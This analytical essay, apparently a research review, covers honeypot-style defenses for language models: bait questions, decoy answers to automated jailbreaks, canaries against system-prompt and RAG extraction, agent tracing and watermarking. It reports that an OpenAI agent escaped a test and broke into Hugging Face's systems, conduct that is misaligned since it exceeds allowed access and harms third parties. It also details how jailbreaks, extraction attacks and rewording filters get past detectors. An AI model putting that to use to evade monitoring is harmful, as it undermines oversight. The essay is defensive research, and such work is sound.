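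Much of what security professionals do is indistinguishable from an attack. Anthropic lists penetration testing, bug bounties and exploit development as "high-risk dual use", and says the legitimate cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorization. A classifier can't determine this from the request, so Fable 5 blocks this work for everyone until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. Blocking a security tester with a signed contract is therefore what Anthropic intended, and a count of classifier errors may not include it. But the tester is still an innocent user, which matters to a provider considering whether to send decoys.

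Safeguards also affect professional security work. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra with its standard safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check whether a weakness is real. Under Daybreak Blue, a program for vetted defenders, it completed 92%.

In biology, the August update was meant to help students, clinicians and people who wanted to understand their symptoms or lab results. Researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design still get the weaker model. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with that work could look very much like a request for help with a poison.

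Novelists risk being flagged as attackers because attackers also use fiction. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* includes "narrative" jailbreaks among its three styles of attack, and a detector that learns to flag fictional framing may also flag a thriller writer's draft. None of the rates above counts fiction writers separately, so it is unclear how often this happens. Some flags are harder to anticipate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's safeguards may interrupt long-running agent tasks or work that doesn't seem directly related to cybersecurity.

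Waiting for several flags before acting against an account protects users who are flagged by chance, but it doesn't separate attackers from professionals whose work resembles an attack. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless conversations at random, a person with 20 conversations would have about a 10% chance of at least one flag, but only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of three or more. False flags aren't random, though. A toxicologist asks about toxins every working day, and a classifier that wrongly flags one of those questions will probably flag similar ones later.

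### What a bait question adds

A provider could use a bait question as a second test. Suppose it asks one in each flagged conversation from the earlier example, and 60% of the flagged attackers take the bait but only 2% of the flagged innocent users do.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 95 | About 5,000 | 1.9% |
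| Flagged, and took the bait | 57 | About 100 | 36% |

The likelihood ratio of the bait question is 30 (0.60 / 0.02). Multiplying the original odds by both ratios, 1/9,999 × 190 × 30, gives odds of 0.57, or 57 to 100, which is the same 36% probability. This is much higher than 1.9%, but most of the people who took the bait are still innocent. The provider has also missed 43 of the 100 attackers, five because the detector did not catch them and 38 because they ignored the question. A second question that was just as good would raise the share to about 94%, leaving 34 attackers and two innocent users.

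That last step is too optimistic if the tests are not independent. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of the other, both among attackers and among innocent users. So the 2% has to be the rate among innocent users whom the detector has already flagged. A developer who measured it on ordinary users might get a much lower number.

The detector flags a locked-out account owner for wanting to get past two-factor authentication. When the system asks which service they have in mind, they take the bait, naming it and pressing for details, because of the same urgent wish to get in that caused the flag. If 20% of flagged innocent users behaved like this, 1,000 of them would take the bait along with 57 attackers, so only about 5% of those who took it would be malicious.

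Tests run by similar models can also make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different classifiers gave to jailbreak attempts. Two classifiers that were fine-tuned language models agreed with each other more closely than the larger one agreed with a probe reading the main model's activations. Combining the larger classifier with the probe also worked better than combining the two language models. If one language model flags the user and another of the same kind judges the reply to the bait, the second result may add much less evidence than its likelihood ratio suggests.

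### The Active Honeypot Guardrail

The most direct attempt to build such a test is the system that Wu and colleagues described in October 2025. It sorts a query into one of thirteen sensitive domains, then assigns it to a stage of activity, such as creation, execution or dissemination. A query about how something was invented belongs to creation, and one about channels and audiences to dissemination. The bait model then writes a question to suit both the domain and the stage. Wu and colleagues made this model by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3 on pairs of user prompts and probing questions. By design, it must not mention procedures, quantities, tools or ways to avoid detection.

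After the system offers bait, another language model judges the user's replies. Evidence of bad intent includes following the bait, asking for finer detail and using evasive language. The system is supposed to collect this evidence over several turns and step in before the conversation reaches anything dangerous.

Wu and colleagues propose two scores for the bait. The feasibility score, *F*, is 0 if the system's message contains nothing a person could act on, 0.5 if it is specific but not usable, and 1 if it amounts to a recipe. The attractiveness score, *A*, runs in an unexpected direction: 0 means that the user clearly took the bait, and 1 that the user ignored it or became suspicious. The Honeypot Utility Score combines them as a harmonic mean:

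HUS = 2*AF* / (*A* + *F*)

Low values of both *A* and *F* are good, but a low HUS doesn't show that the bait was good, because a harmonic mean is 0 whenever one number is 0 and the other isn't. A harmless question that every attacker ignored (*A* = 1, *F* = 0) would score 0, and so would a complete recipe for a weapon if the attacker took the bait (*A* = 0, *F* = 1). Using 1 − *A* and 1 − *F* in the formula would fix this, since the result would be high only if the bait was both effective and safe.

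The other measure, the Defense Efficacy Rate, is the share of test requests that the system handles correctly, either by blocking an attack or by letting a harmless request through. This is ordinary accuracy, and it is informative only if the test contains both kinds of request.

The experiment tested the defense on GPT-4o using MHJ, a set of multi-turn jailbreaks, and ActorAttack, an automated method that rewrites its prompts in response to the model's answers. GPT-4o's own safety training stopped 19.96% of the attacks, and the full honeypot system stopped 98.05%. The average *A* was 0.0818 and the average *F* was 0.0750, so the simulated attackers usually took the bait and the system's messages usually contained little of use to them. Wu and colleagues don't report the HUS, but these averages would give about 0.08, or 0.92 with the corrected formula.

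The 98% doesn't measure how often the system blocks harmless requests, because MHJ contains none. A system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The claim in the paper's abstract that the system preserves the experience of benign users is therefore untested. The result also doesn't show that the bait worked, because the complete system includes the filter that strips usable detail from the main model's replies. The filter might have stopped nearly all the attacks by itself, and Wu and colleagues did not test it without the bait.

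They call the paper "a very simple preprint" and promise larger experiments. In OpenAI's more recent fixed jailbreak tests, from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of prompts, depending on the category, without outside safeguards. The attacks were different, so these figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 20%, but a new defense now has to improve on a much higher baseline.

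The experiment is some evidence that attackers take bait, but without the rate at which innocent people take it, we can't work out the likelihood ratio for the calculation in the previous section.

### Whether bait reveals intent or creates it

Even a measured ratio would not establish what taking the bait means. Wu and colleagues want their questions to give users a sense of progress, and they allow the system to simulate signs of a "bypass" when necessary. A student might ask how two-factor authentication works. The system explains, adds that some services have a weaker backup method, and asks whether she would like to look at a particular one. If she says yes, she has shown interest in a way around a security measure, but only after the system brought it up. The legal doctrine of entrapment addresses similar worries about police officers.

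A question such as "Which service is it, and whose account?" can't give anyone a new goal, because the answer was settled before the system asked. However, a thief can lie and say that the account is his own. A more tempting question gives the thief a reason to reveal himself, but it also encourages the student to say yes.

A more tempting question can make the test worse even if it catches more attackers. Suppose it raises the response rate from 60% to 75% among flagged attackers and from 2% to 10% among flagged innocent users. The provider now catches 71 attackers instead of 57, but it also wrongly accuses about 500 innocent users instead of 100, so the share of accusations that are correct falls from 36% to 12%.

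A developer could test how often bait creates harmful intent. It could recruit people with ordinary reasons for asking about sensitive subjects, randomly give half of them bait and the other half neutral follow-up questions, and count how many in each group went on to request something harmful. The bait would have caused any excess in the group that received it. The experiment by Wu and colleagues couldn't detect this effect because its attackers had a harmful goal from the start.

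Providers can also openly ask users to show that they are authorized. OpenAI invites some flagged users to apply for its trusted access programs, where it checks their identity and, for some kinds of work, which organization they belong to. Faking an identity takes more effort than lying in a chat. These programs suit the security tester with a contract but do little for the locked-out owner, who wants to get into an account quickly and has no reason to join a program for security professionals.

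## Decoy answers to jailbreak attempts

Bait questions and identity checks help a provider find out who is asking. A decoy answer can work even if the provider never finds out, because it usually has to fool another program. Research on decoy answers has mostly dealt with automated or scripted attacks, in which no person reads the replies as they arrive.

### How an automated jailbreak searches

An automated jailbreak keeps rewriting its prompts until its judge model classifies a reply as a success or the attacker's budget runs out. According to *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an attack that takes several turns usually moves to the next turn only if the judge scores the current reply higher than every earlier one. Otherwise it rewrites the prompt for the same turn and tries again, up to a limit.

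The judge's score therefore determines both which prompts the attacking model pursues and when the search stops. A decoy that earns the top score ends the attack early. Other misleading scores can also help the defender, because they lead the attacking model to build on prompts that weren't working or abandon ones that were.

### Ending the search early

ProAct, which replaces a model's refusals with fakes, tries to make attacks end early. Many of its fakes agree to help, then present a long, meaningless string of codes that supposedly contains the procedure, perhaps with the address of a website for decoding it. Zhao and colleagues found that the most common disguises were emoji, ROT13 (which shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet) and three standard ways of writing data as characters. When the model that writes the fakes could choose any approach, 91% of them convinced the judge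 in the test. When it had to use a single disguise, the share was between 73% and 84%.

The tests of ProAct covered six models, four automated attacks and four sets of harmful requests, for a total of 96 combinations. With ProAct, the attack success rate was below 5% in 48 of them, although in some of these it was already that low without ProAct. The largest drop was from 94% to 0%. On GPT-5-mini the average drop was only 11 percentage points, because several of the attacks rarely worked on it in the first place.

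ProAct produces decoys only in response to refusals, so an attack that avoids refusals never receives one. This probably explains its weaker results against X-Teaming, an attack that builds up to the harmful request over a conversation. On one set of requests, ProAct reduced X-Teaming's success rate against the model Qwen-32B only from 95% to 80%.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how many of the successful defenses were due to decoys. On the same set of requests, the attacker's judge had accepted a decoy in 69% of the successful defenses. The rest presumably came from the target model's ordinary resistance to jailbreaks.

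The ProAct paper concludes that the defense has no effect on normal use, because two models got identical scores with and without it on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as word limits. But IFEval gives a model little reason to refuse, so ProAct would rarely have switched on. A more informative test would use harmless requests that models wrongly refuse, since ProAct gives nonsensical answers to those.

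### Misleading the judge with a true answer

Gong and colleagues' system, D-Judge, rewrites every reply before it leaves the provider, so it doesn't have to identify suspicious users first. A small model rewords the reply so that a judge rates it as more harmful, while keeping its meaning. Another model checks that the original and the rewritten version imply each other. If they don't, the first model tries again, up to five times. The content is still genuine and only the attacker's judge is supposed to be misled, so the rewritten reply isn't a decoy answer.

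In one example, the original reply explains that some people illegally download copyrighted material through file-sharing networks and risk fines or prison. The rewritten reply tells the reader to use those networks and accept fines and prison as consequences. The judge's score rises from 3 to 4 out of 5.

Gong and colleagues tested D-Judge on OpenAI's GPT-4o with 159 harmful requests and five multi-turn attacks. The average attack success rate was 58.3% with no defense and 8.6% with D-Judge. They also retested ProAct, which reduced the rate only to 42.4%, slightly worse than the 40.4% with a filter that blocks what it detects.

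Further experiments suggest that D-Judge does more than end attacks early. X-Teaming succeeded 73.0% of the time without a defense and 17.0% with D-Judge. When the attack kept searching after a top score, its success rate against D-Judge rose to 30.8%, still less than half the undefended rate. A version of the rewriter that made replies seem less harmful also worked, with an attack success rate of 34.8%, which suggests that misleading the attack in either direction can disrupt its search.

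Better judges are harder to mislead. With GPT-4o as the attacker's judge, D-Judge reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 51.6% to 6.4%, but with the newer GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rate fell only from 65.2% to 34.8%. Newer targets also have less to gain from the defense. X-Teaming succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.4 only 11.0% of the time, and D-Judge reduced this to 2.6%.

The main problem with these results is that Gong and colleagues scored each attack on the target's reply before D-Judge rewrote it, whereas the attacker receives the rewritten reply. They had a good reason, since D-Judge distorts judges' scores, and the results still show that the attacker's search went badly. But the rewriter is instructed to endorse the user's harmful goal, delete warnings and turn descriptions into commands, without adding new facts. Human reviewers examined a sample of the rewrites that had passed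 the check and found that about one in ten did not contain the same amount of usable information as the original.

Ordinary users receive rewritten replies too. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, the average score fell from 8.99 to 8.34. A judge model gives those scores, and D-Judge may have caused part of the fall by misleading that model too. IFEval scores hardly changed. Neither test measures whether replies lose their cautions. For example, a reply to a patient who asks about combining two medicines could lose both the word "may" and the advice to ask a pharmacist.

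### Keeping the attacker talking

HoneyTrap, which Li and colleagues presented in January 2026, is meant to prolong the attack. It consists of four agents, each of them a language model with its own role:

- The Threat Interceptor pauses briefly and then gives a vague reply. The pauses lengthen and the replies become vaguer as the conversation grows more suspicious.
- The Misdirection Controller writes the decoys, using technical language to make the attacker feel close to success.
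- The Forensic Tracker records each turn, names the attacker's strategy and writes a report for the other agents.
- The System Harmonizer reads what the others produce and decides how strongly to respond.

Together they lengthen each exchange by up to 1.5 seconds. Li and colleagues regard this delay as part of the defense because it slows the attacker down.

The HoneyTrap paper introduces a test set called MTJ-Pro, with 100 attacking conversations and 100 harmless ones, each 3 to 10 turns long. The attacks use seven strategies, such as role play, flawed arguments and gradual changes of topic. One attack tries to get the model to write an article falsely claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. It begins with a remark about transparency in government, and over three turns HoneyTrap's estimate of the probability that the user is malicious rises from 9% to 34% to 55%.

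An attack succeeds if a judge model rates the harmfulness of any reply in the conversation at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues add two measures of deception. The Mislead Success Rate is the share of conversations in which at least one reply scores exactly 2. Attack Resource Consumption is the average number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) used per conversation.

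| Target model | Attack success, HoneyTrap | Attack success, best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4 | 5.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 9.4% | 26.4% |

HoneyTrap's headline result is an average reduction of 68.77% in attack success, which is close to the figure obtained by comparing it with the average of the four alternative defenses. Compared with the best alternative for each model, HoneyTrap reduces attack success by between 37% and 64%. All four target models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

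Even that advantage disappears when people judge the replies. Human reviewers found harmful replies in 6% of conversations with HoneyTrap and 5% with Self-Reminder, which only adds a prompt telling the model to behave responsibly. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that HoneyTrap had the lowest attack success rate with every judge.

HoneyTrap has by far the highest Mislead Success Rate, with 53% on GPT-3.5-turbo compared with 24% for the best alternative. But the alternatives don't try to mislead anyone, so the 24% suggests that a score of 2 often just means a cautious answer. The attacks also come from a fixed set of conversations, so the measure can't show whether an attacker believed anything. The fixed conversations affect Attack Resource Consumption too. If the attacker's messages and the number of turns are the same under every defense, the extra tokens must come from HoneyTrap's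 longer replies, which the provider has to generate even if the attacker has to pay for them.

Li and colleagues also report success rates of 2% to 17% for "adaptive" attacks, which pack a whole jailbreak into one elaborate prompt. These prompts are prepared in advance and don't respond to anything HoneyTrap does, so the attacks are not adaptive in the usual sense.

With HoneyTrap running, a judge gave replies in harmless conversations average quality scores of 7.06 to 8.39. Li and colleagues call this comparable to the models' normal performance but give no scores for the same models without HoneyTrap. The conversations were also ordinary writing, mathematics and coding exercises, which a detector is unlikely to flag.

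### Training a model to fail uselessly

These systems all add components around the model. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey et al., 2026) changes the model itself, so that if an attack gets past its training to refuse, the answer is more likely to be useless. An uncensored model first wrote decoy answers to harmful requests. One answer to a request for help writing malware is to tap the left Ctrl key three times and then the right one. Another involves a quantum computer made from a toaster oven and a bicycle.

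The training makes both decoys and real harmful answers less likely, so that the model still prefers to refuse. It also teaches the model to rank a decoy above a real harmful answer. Let *s*(*y*) be the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to answer *y*. For each pair of a decoy *d* and a harmful answer *h*, the ranking part of the training minimizes

−log σ(β[*s*(*d*) − *s*(*h*) − *m*])

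where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The result is small when the decoy is more likely than the harmful answer by more than a margin *m*, and β controls how sharply the penalty rises when it isn't.

Simko and colleagues applied this to two small models, Llama-3 8B and Qwen-3 8B, on top of two existing training defenses, and attacked each of the four resulting models in two ways. Attack success fell in seven of the eight combinations and rose from 47.4% to 54.6% in the other. The average drop across all eight was about 12 percentage points. The models remained easy to break, as the stronger attack, which learned from its own successes, still worked more than half the time. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, and in most tests the models became no less truthful on harmless questions.

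Six AI safety researchers from outside the team rated samples of Qwen-3's answers to jailbreak attempts from 0 to 4 for usability. Adding the decoy training to one existing defense lowered the average rating from 2.43 to 1.71. Refusals rose only from 29% to 34%, so the answers themselves had probably become less useful. Adding it to the other defense lowered the average from 1.95 to 0.84, but refusals rose from 25% to 57%, which accounts for part of the improvement.

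The approach did badly against an attacker who had access to the model's internals and tuned inputs there specifically to get usable instructions. Adding decoys to training made the models more vulnerable to this attack in three of four cases. Customers of a commercial service don't have that access, but anyone can get it for a model whose weights are public.

### What a lower score shows

These studies all report a fall in attack success, but they count different things.

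| Defense | Whose replies change | What counts as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| ProAct | Anyone whom the model refuses | A success reported by the attack program, apparently corrected for decoys |
| D-Judge | Everyone | A harmful reply before rewriting |
| HoneyTrap | Users whose queries seem malicious | Any reply that a judge model scores 4 or 5 |
| Decoy training | Anyone, since the model itself changes | The average verdict of four automated judges |

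ProAct's figures are the most puzzling. Zhao and colleagues write that they took success rates from the attack programs' reports. But an attack program reports a success when its judge accepts a decoy, so they must have reclassified those cases as failures, though they don't explain how.

If they did so correctly, the figures show that an unattended attack program ended up with less harmful content, but not that a person would have. Someone who opened the results and found a page of meaningless emoji could run the program again with a better judge, and the decoy would have gained the provider only a little time.

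An automated judge that mistakes decoys for real harmful answers can also make a defense look worse than it is. On a sample of 1,000 answers of each kind, the judges in *Training with Honeypots* flagged 93.3% of real harmful answers and 90.6% of decoys. If the training had only replaced harmful answers with decoys, the scores would barely have changed. Most of the 12-point fall therefore probably came from refusals and other answers the judges no longer flagged. The scores didn't capture much of the other benefit, which was that the answers still flagged were less usable.

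An automated judge can detect more decoys if it is instructed to look for them. Simko and colleagues told a stronger model to look for misleading or nonsensical steps, and it rated 78.2% of the harmful answers but only 36.1% of the decoys as usable. Many published results rely on much cruder methods. The main judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts a reply as a successful jailbreak if it is at least ten characters long, isn't a blocking or error message, and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. It would count nearly every decoy described here as a success.

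If a provider quietly answered attacks with decoys, outside safety researchers using such a judge would report that its model was very easy to jailbreak. They might also spend weeks trying to work out which of their successes were real.

None of these studies measured whether a reply helped a person do anything harmful. The closest evidence comes from the six researchers, who rated the answers but didn't try to use them.

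### Decoys and refusals at the same cost

A decoy system uses extra computation that a provider could instead use for a better detector that simply refuses. No study directly compares these two options, but Zhao and colleagues give enough information for a rough comparison. They ran two strong attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with four sets of requests and measured the extra tokens each defense used.

| Defense | Average attack success | Extra tokens generated per harmless request | Extra tokens generated per attack |
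|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own refusals | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| Filter on the user's prompt, with refusals | 61% | 2 | 2 |
| ProAct | 33% | 3 | 814 |
| Filter on the model's reply, with refusals | 30% | 2,037 | 3,719 |
| Filter on the reply, with ProAct | 19% | Not reported | Not reported |

ProAct did about as well as the filter on the reply and generated far fewer tokens. Both with ProAct and with no added defense, the target model decides when to refuse, and only what the user receives differs. Comparing these two cases therefore shows that replacing refusals with decoys had a large effect against these attacks.

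But the filter in the table uses a lot of compute, because three agents discuss each reply. A provider today would compare ProAct with a system that uses less, like that of Cunningham and colleagues. The comparison is less favorable for HoneyTrap, which needs four agents, while Zhao and colleagues measured that a reminder prompt adds only 53 tokens to each request. The human reviewers found that HoneyTrap and the reminder prompt let through about the same number of harmful replies.

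A provider could also interrupt the search by suspending the account. In the earlier PAIR experiment, 64% of the successful attacks needed more than three attempts. Suspending the user after three refusals would have stopped those attacks without deceiving anyone, as long as the attacker had no second account. It would also have locked out some innocent users, but they would have known and could have appealed. None of the studies tested this.

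### How convincing a decoy can safely be

A string of meaningless codes can't help anyone build a weapon, but it won't fool a person for long, or a judge that can run a decoder. A decoy has to resemble the real answer to convince a more careful reader, and the closer the resemblance, the more of the real answer it may contain.

Simko and colleagues made four sets of decoys, from plainly absurd to nearly realistic, and trained models on each. One judge identified harmful answers that the models gave under attack, and a model instructed to recognize decoys judged whether those answers were usable. For Llama-3 8B, all of the harmful answers were judged usable after training on the most absurd set, compared with 47% after training on the most realistic set. They suggest that absurd decoys are too far from real answers to influence how the model fails. Qwen-3 8B showed no clear pattern.

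The same model rated 14.5% of the most absurd decoys as usable, but 76% of the most realistic ones. For Llama-3, then, the most realistic decoys gave the best protection but would also be the most dangerous to send to an attacker. This matters less when decoys are used only for training, but HoneyTrap and ProAct send theirs to the user.

A decoy can give away useful information even if its crucial step is false. A fake procedure may list the right stages in the right order, or name the step where beginners usually fail. An expert may only need to correct the error. ProAct reduces this risk by giving the model that writes its decoys a summary of at most five words. But so short a summary makes it hard to write a decoy that fits a detailed question.

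Some requests have no decoy that is both safe and convincing. The attacker in MTJ-Pro who wants a false article about a president's addiction doesn't care whether it is accurate, so a believable decoy gives them what they wanted. The same applies to propaganda, fake reviews and threatening letters. Simko and colleagues recognized the problem and told their decoy writer to make such articles obviously unconvincing to people, but those articles would hardly deceive a human attacker either.

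A decoy may also harm someone who acts on it. False steps for bypassing two-factor authentication will mostly waste a locked-out account owner's time, though repeated failures might lock the account for longer. The danger is greater in chemistry and medicine. A parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product may ask how much of it is poisonous, and a crude filter could mistake this for a question about poisoning someone. If the model then gave a reassuring false answer, the parent might not look for help elsewhere, as they would after a refusal.

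False positives like this are plausible. In the outside test of Claude Fable 5, safeguards blocked 8 of 15 harmless medical questions. If they had triggered convincing decoys instead, the test would have produced eight false medical answers.

Simko and colleagues limit this danger by telling their decoy writer not to mention real chemicals, tools, quantities or suppliers. They also require the answer to look like a joke to a human reader. That requirement is sensible for protecting innocent people, but it means giving up on deceiving anyone who reads the answer.

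### False text outside the conversation

Users share the answers they get. A student may paste one into a forum, a programmer may put it in a shared project, and an employee may add it to a company manual. Other people then read it without knowing that a chatbot wrote it or that the provider meant it to be false. Search engines can index the text, and other AI systems can retrieve it or train on it.

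The low base rate of attacks makes this worse. In the earlier example, more than 98% of the conversations that a good detector flagged were harmless, so nearly all the decoys would go to people who had asked in good faith. These people are probably also more likely than attackers to share the decoys, because they have no reason to hide them.

The damage from this would depend on the kind of decoy. People are unlikely to build on a meaningless string of emoji, but the decoys HoneyTrap is meant to produce, with professional language and a plausible tone, could last much longer. None of the studies tracked a decoy beyond the conversation where the user received it, so the size of the problem is unknown. The provider can't withdraw a decoy once someone has copied it, and unless the decoy carries a hidden mark, it looks like any other mistake by the model.

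## Hidden tags and canaries that trace a user or a leak

A provider that marked its decoys could at least recognize them when they turned up elsewhere. It could also mark true answers, or text that users should never see. A canary hidden in a chatbot's instructions or private documents reveals a leak when it appears in a reply. A canary in an answer, such as an invented detail or a link that exists nowhere else, can show when someone has reused the answer. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern spread over the wording of a whole text, so a reader can't find and delete it as they could a suspicious link.

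### Canaries in hidden instructions

Most chatbots work from a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that the user doesn't see. Attackers try to make the model recite it, either to copy the product or to plan further attacks. One obvious way to detect a leak is to put a random string in the system prompt and watch for it in the replies. Rebuff and Vigil, two open-source security tools, both do this.

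In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested the tools with 11,000 prompts that could extract the instructions of an application running on GPT-3.5-turbo. Vigil's canary check caught none of them, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% of any type of attack.

The checks failed because the instructions leaked without the canary. Vigil and Rebuff both put the canary in front of the system prompt, between special punctuation marks. When an attacker asked for the instructions, the model apparently didn't treat the canary as part of them and left it out. Vigil's punctuation may also have made the canary look like a code comment. Moving the canary into the middle of the instructions didn't help Vigil and helped Rebuff only slightly.

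Telling the model about the canary did help. Gakh and Bahsi added a line to the system prompt that described the string as a secret and told the model to include it only if someone asked for the instructions. Rebuff then caught 72% of the attacks overall, ranging from 41% of the plainest requests to 94% of one elaborate type. With this approach, the alarm depends on the model following one of the developer's instructions during an attack that may tell it to ignore them all. It also misses a leak if the attacker asks for an encoded reply, since the string no longer appears in its original form.

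A small classifier that reads only the user's prompt may be a better detector here than a canary. In the same tests, one caught 98.6% of the attacks, though it also flagged 5% of harmless prompts.

### Canaries in private documents

Many company assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a private collection for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's prompt. An attacker who asks enough questions can copy much of the collection. Comparing each reply with the retrieved passages doesn't reliably reveal such copying, because legitimate answers draw on those passages too.

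*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CanaryRAG, which adds meaningless strings to each passage before the model reads it. Ordinary answers don't need these strings, but the model will probably copy them if an attacker gets it to recite the passage.

CanaryRAG checks a model's reply for canaries before the user sees it. The model writes one token at a time and a canary may be several tokens long, so CanaryRAG collects the output in short buffers. It joins each new buffer to the previous one, searches the pair, and releases the earlier buffer only if it finds no canary. Searching the pair also catches a canary that begins in one buffer and ends in the next. When CanaryRAG finds a canary, it stops the reply.

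An attacker who expects canaries might tell the model to leave out odd strings or disguise its output. To detect such instructions, CanaryRAG runs a second copy of the request in parallel, with an added instruction to recite the canaries. The user never sees this second reply, which contains the canaries when the question is ordinary. If the user has told the model to suppress them, that instruction also affects the second copy, and the missing canaries set off the alarm.

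Xie and colleagues attacked three assistants, each with 500 passages, using two automated methods and up to 1,500 attempts per attack. Without a defense, the attacks recovered an average of 72% of the passages. The best of the older defenses reduced this to 43%, and CanaryRAG reduced it to 3%, even though the attacker could keep trying after each alarm. In a separate test of two kinds of attack designed to hide the canaries, the system detected 94% to 96% of the attacks. Without the second copy, it detected only 52% of one kind and 23% of the other. CanaryRAG nearly doubles the computation, but users hardly wait longer because the two copies run in parallel.

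It isn't clear why these models copied their canaries when GPT-3.5 left Vigil's out. The two experiments used different models, attacks and strings.

CanaryRAG raised false alarms on 0.08% to 0.15% of harmless requests. Even that rate could produce more false alarms than true ones if attacks were rare. But copying a whole collection takes many requests, so a provider could wait for several alarms before acting against an account.

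CanaryRAG is closer to Spitzner's honeypot principle than most chatbot defenses are, because few users have a legitimate reason to make the string appear. One exception might be an employee who asks for the exact wording of a company policy. Xie and colleagues reply that users who want exact quotations usually want them from public texts, such as laws, which don't need this protection. CanaryRAG isn't meant to stop someone from getting individual facts in the model's own words.

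### Tracing an AI agent to its owner

A canary in an answer works after the text has left the provider's system. If the provider puts a link unique to that reply in the text, a visit to the link shows that someone has the text. The visitor may be the original user or a colleague who received the reply from the user.

A related method plants the canary in text that an AI agent will read. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) use it to find the account behind an agent that is causing harm. Suppose an agent is running a romance scam. The victim doesn't know who is behind the messages. The model's provider has the account details but doesn't know which conversation is the scam. An investigator takes over the victim's side of the conversation, mentions a unique reference number and notes the time. The provider then searches its logs from around that time for the number.

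The same problem arose by accident in 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack but could not tell from the traffic whose agent it was. The two companies found the explanation only after they connected their separate investigations.

An exact code works very well if the agent's operator isn't trying to hide. The search recovered every code that Chocron and colleagues put in a conversation or a server's response. Some agents that read web pages lost the code while extracting the text, so its position on the page mattered.

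An operator who wants to hide can have another program reword everything before it reaches the model, which destroys exact codes. The investigator instead uses properties that rewording tends to preserve, such as a caller's anger or the subject of a web page. Each property is common, but a particular combination is rarer. The researchers listed 30 possible properties for conversations and chose five at random for each test, which allows 142,506 combinations. A classifier then searched the provider's logs for sessions with at least three of the five properties, or at least four for web pages and hacking exercises.

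| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched | Marked sessions found after general rewording | Marked sessions found after targeted rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The last column shows the effect of a filter built with the full list of possible properties, but without knowing which five were in use. The filter made tracing largely ineffective for conversations but had little effect for web pages, which tend to express the same property in many places. It also removed information the agent needed. In separate runs of the hacking exercises, it cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%.

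The false matches are a serious problem for an investigation. If 10,000 conversations were active at the relevant time, a 1.5% false-match rate would produce 150 innocent matches. A stricter rule, requiring six of nine properties, reduced the rate to 0.20% but found only 79% of the marked conversations. If errors were independent, repeating the search with new canaries would cut the 150 innocent matches to about two, but the same users may well match again. Chocron and colleagues treat matches as candidates for review and want only authorized bodies to be able to request a search.

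An exact code is unlikely to match by chance, but it can still lead to the wrong person. The victim of the romance scam might paste the conversation into a chatbot to ask whether it looks suspicious. If the victim used the same provider at about the same time, the search would find their account too.

### How a watermark hides in the wording

Detecting a watermark doesn't require any particular string to survive. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known design. Before the model chooses each token, the system uses the previous token and, in private versions, a secret key to select a random "green list" covering a share γ of the vocabulary, then makes the tokens on that list slightly more likely. The model therefore tends to choose a green word when several would fit, but the change has almost no effect when only one would,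 such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens, without running the model. If *g* of a text's *T* tokens are green, the test is

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Text written without the key should contain about γ*T* green tokens, and *z* measures how many standard deviations the count is above that. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated marked texts of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, which contained 159.5 green tokens on average, against 100 expected by chance. The test detected 98.4% of them at a threshold of *z* = 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. In most of the texts it missed, the model had little choice of words, often because it was reproducing something it had memorized.

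### Picking one account out of a billion

This test shows whether a model wrote a text. To find out who requested it, the provider could give each account its own key and test the text with all of them. With a billion accounts, even very rare errors add up. To keep the chance of any false match to 1 in 1,000, each test can have a false-positive probability of at most

*p* = 0.001 / 1,000,000,000 = 10⁻¹²

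which requires *z* to be about 7. If a share *q* of the text's tokens is green, the length needed is

*T* = γ(1 − γ) × [*z* / (*q* − γ)]²

With γ = 0.5 and *q* = 0.7, this gives about 310 tokens, or somewhat fewer words. Recognizing only that the text came from the provider, with a single key and the same 1 in 1,000 risk, would take about 60 tokens. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) proves more generally that, at some lengths, a watermark can almost certainly be detected but any method of identifying the user will almost certainly fail.

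The figure of 310 tokens is optimistic. If 70% is only the average share of green tokens, about half of the marked texts of this length will fall below the threshold. Catching 95% of marked texts would take about 460 tokens. The 1 in 1,000 risk also applies to each text checked, so a provider that checked a million texts that none of its users had generated would wrongly name someone about 1,000 times.

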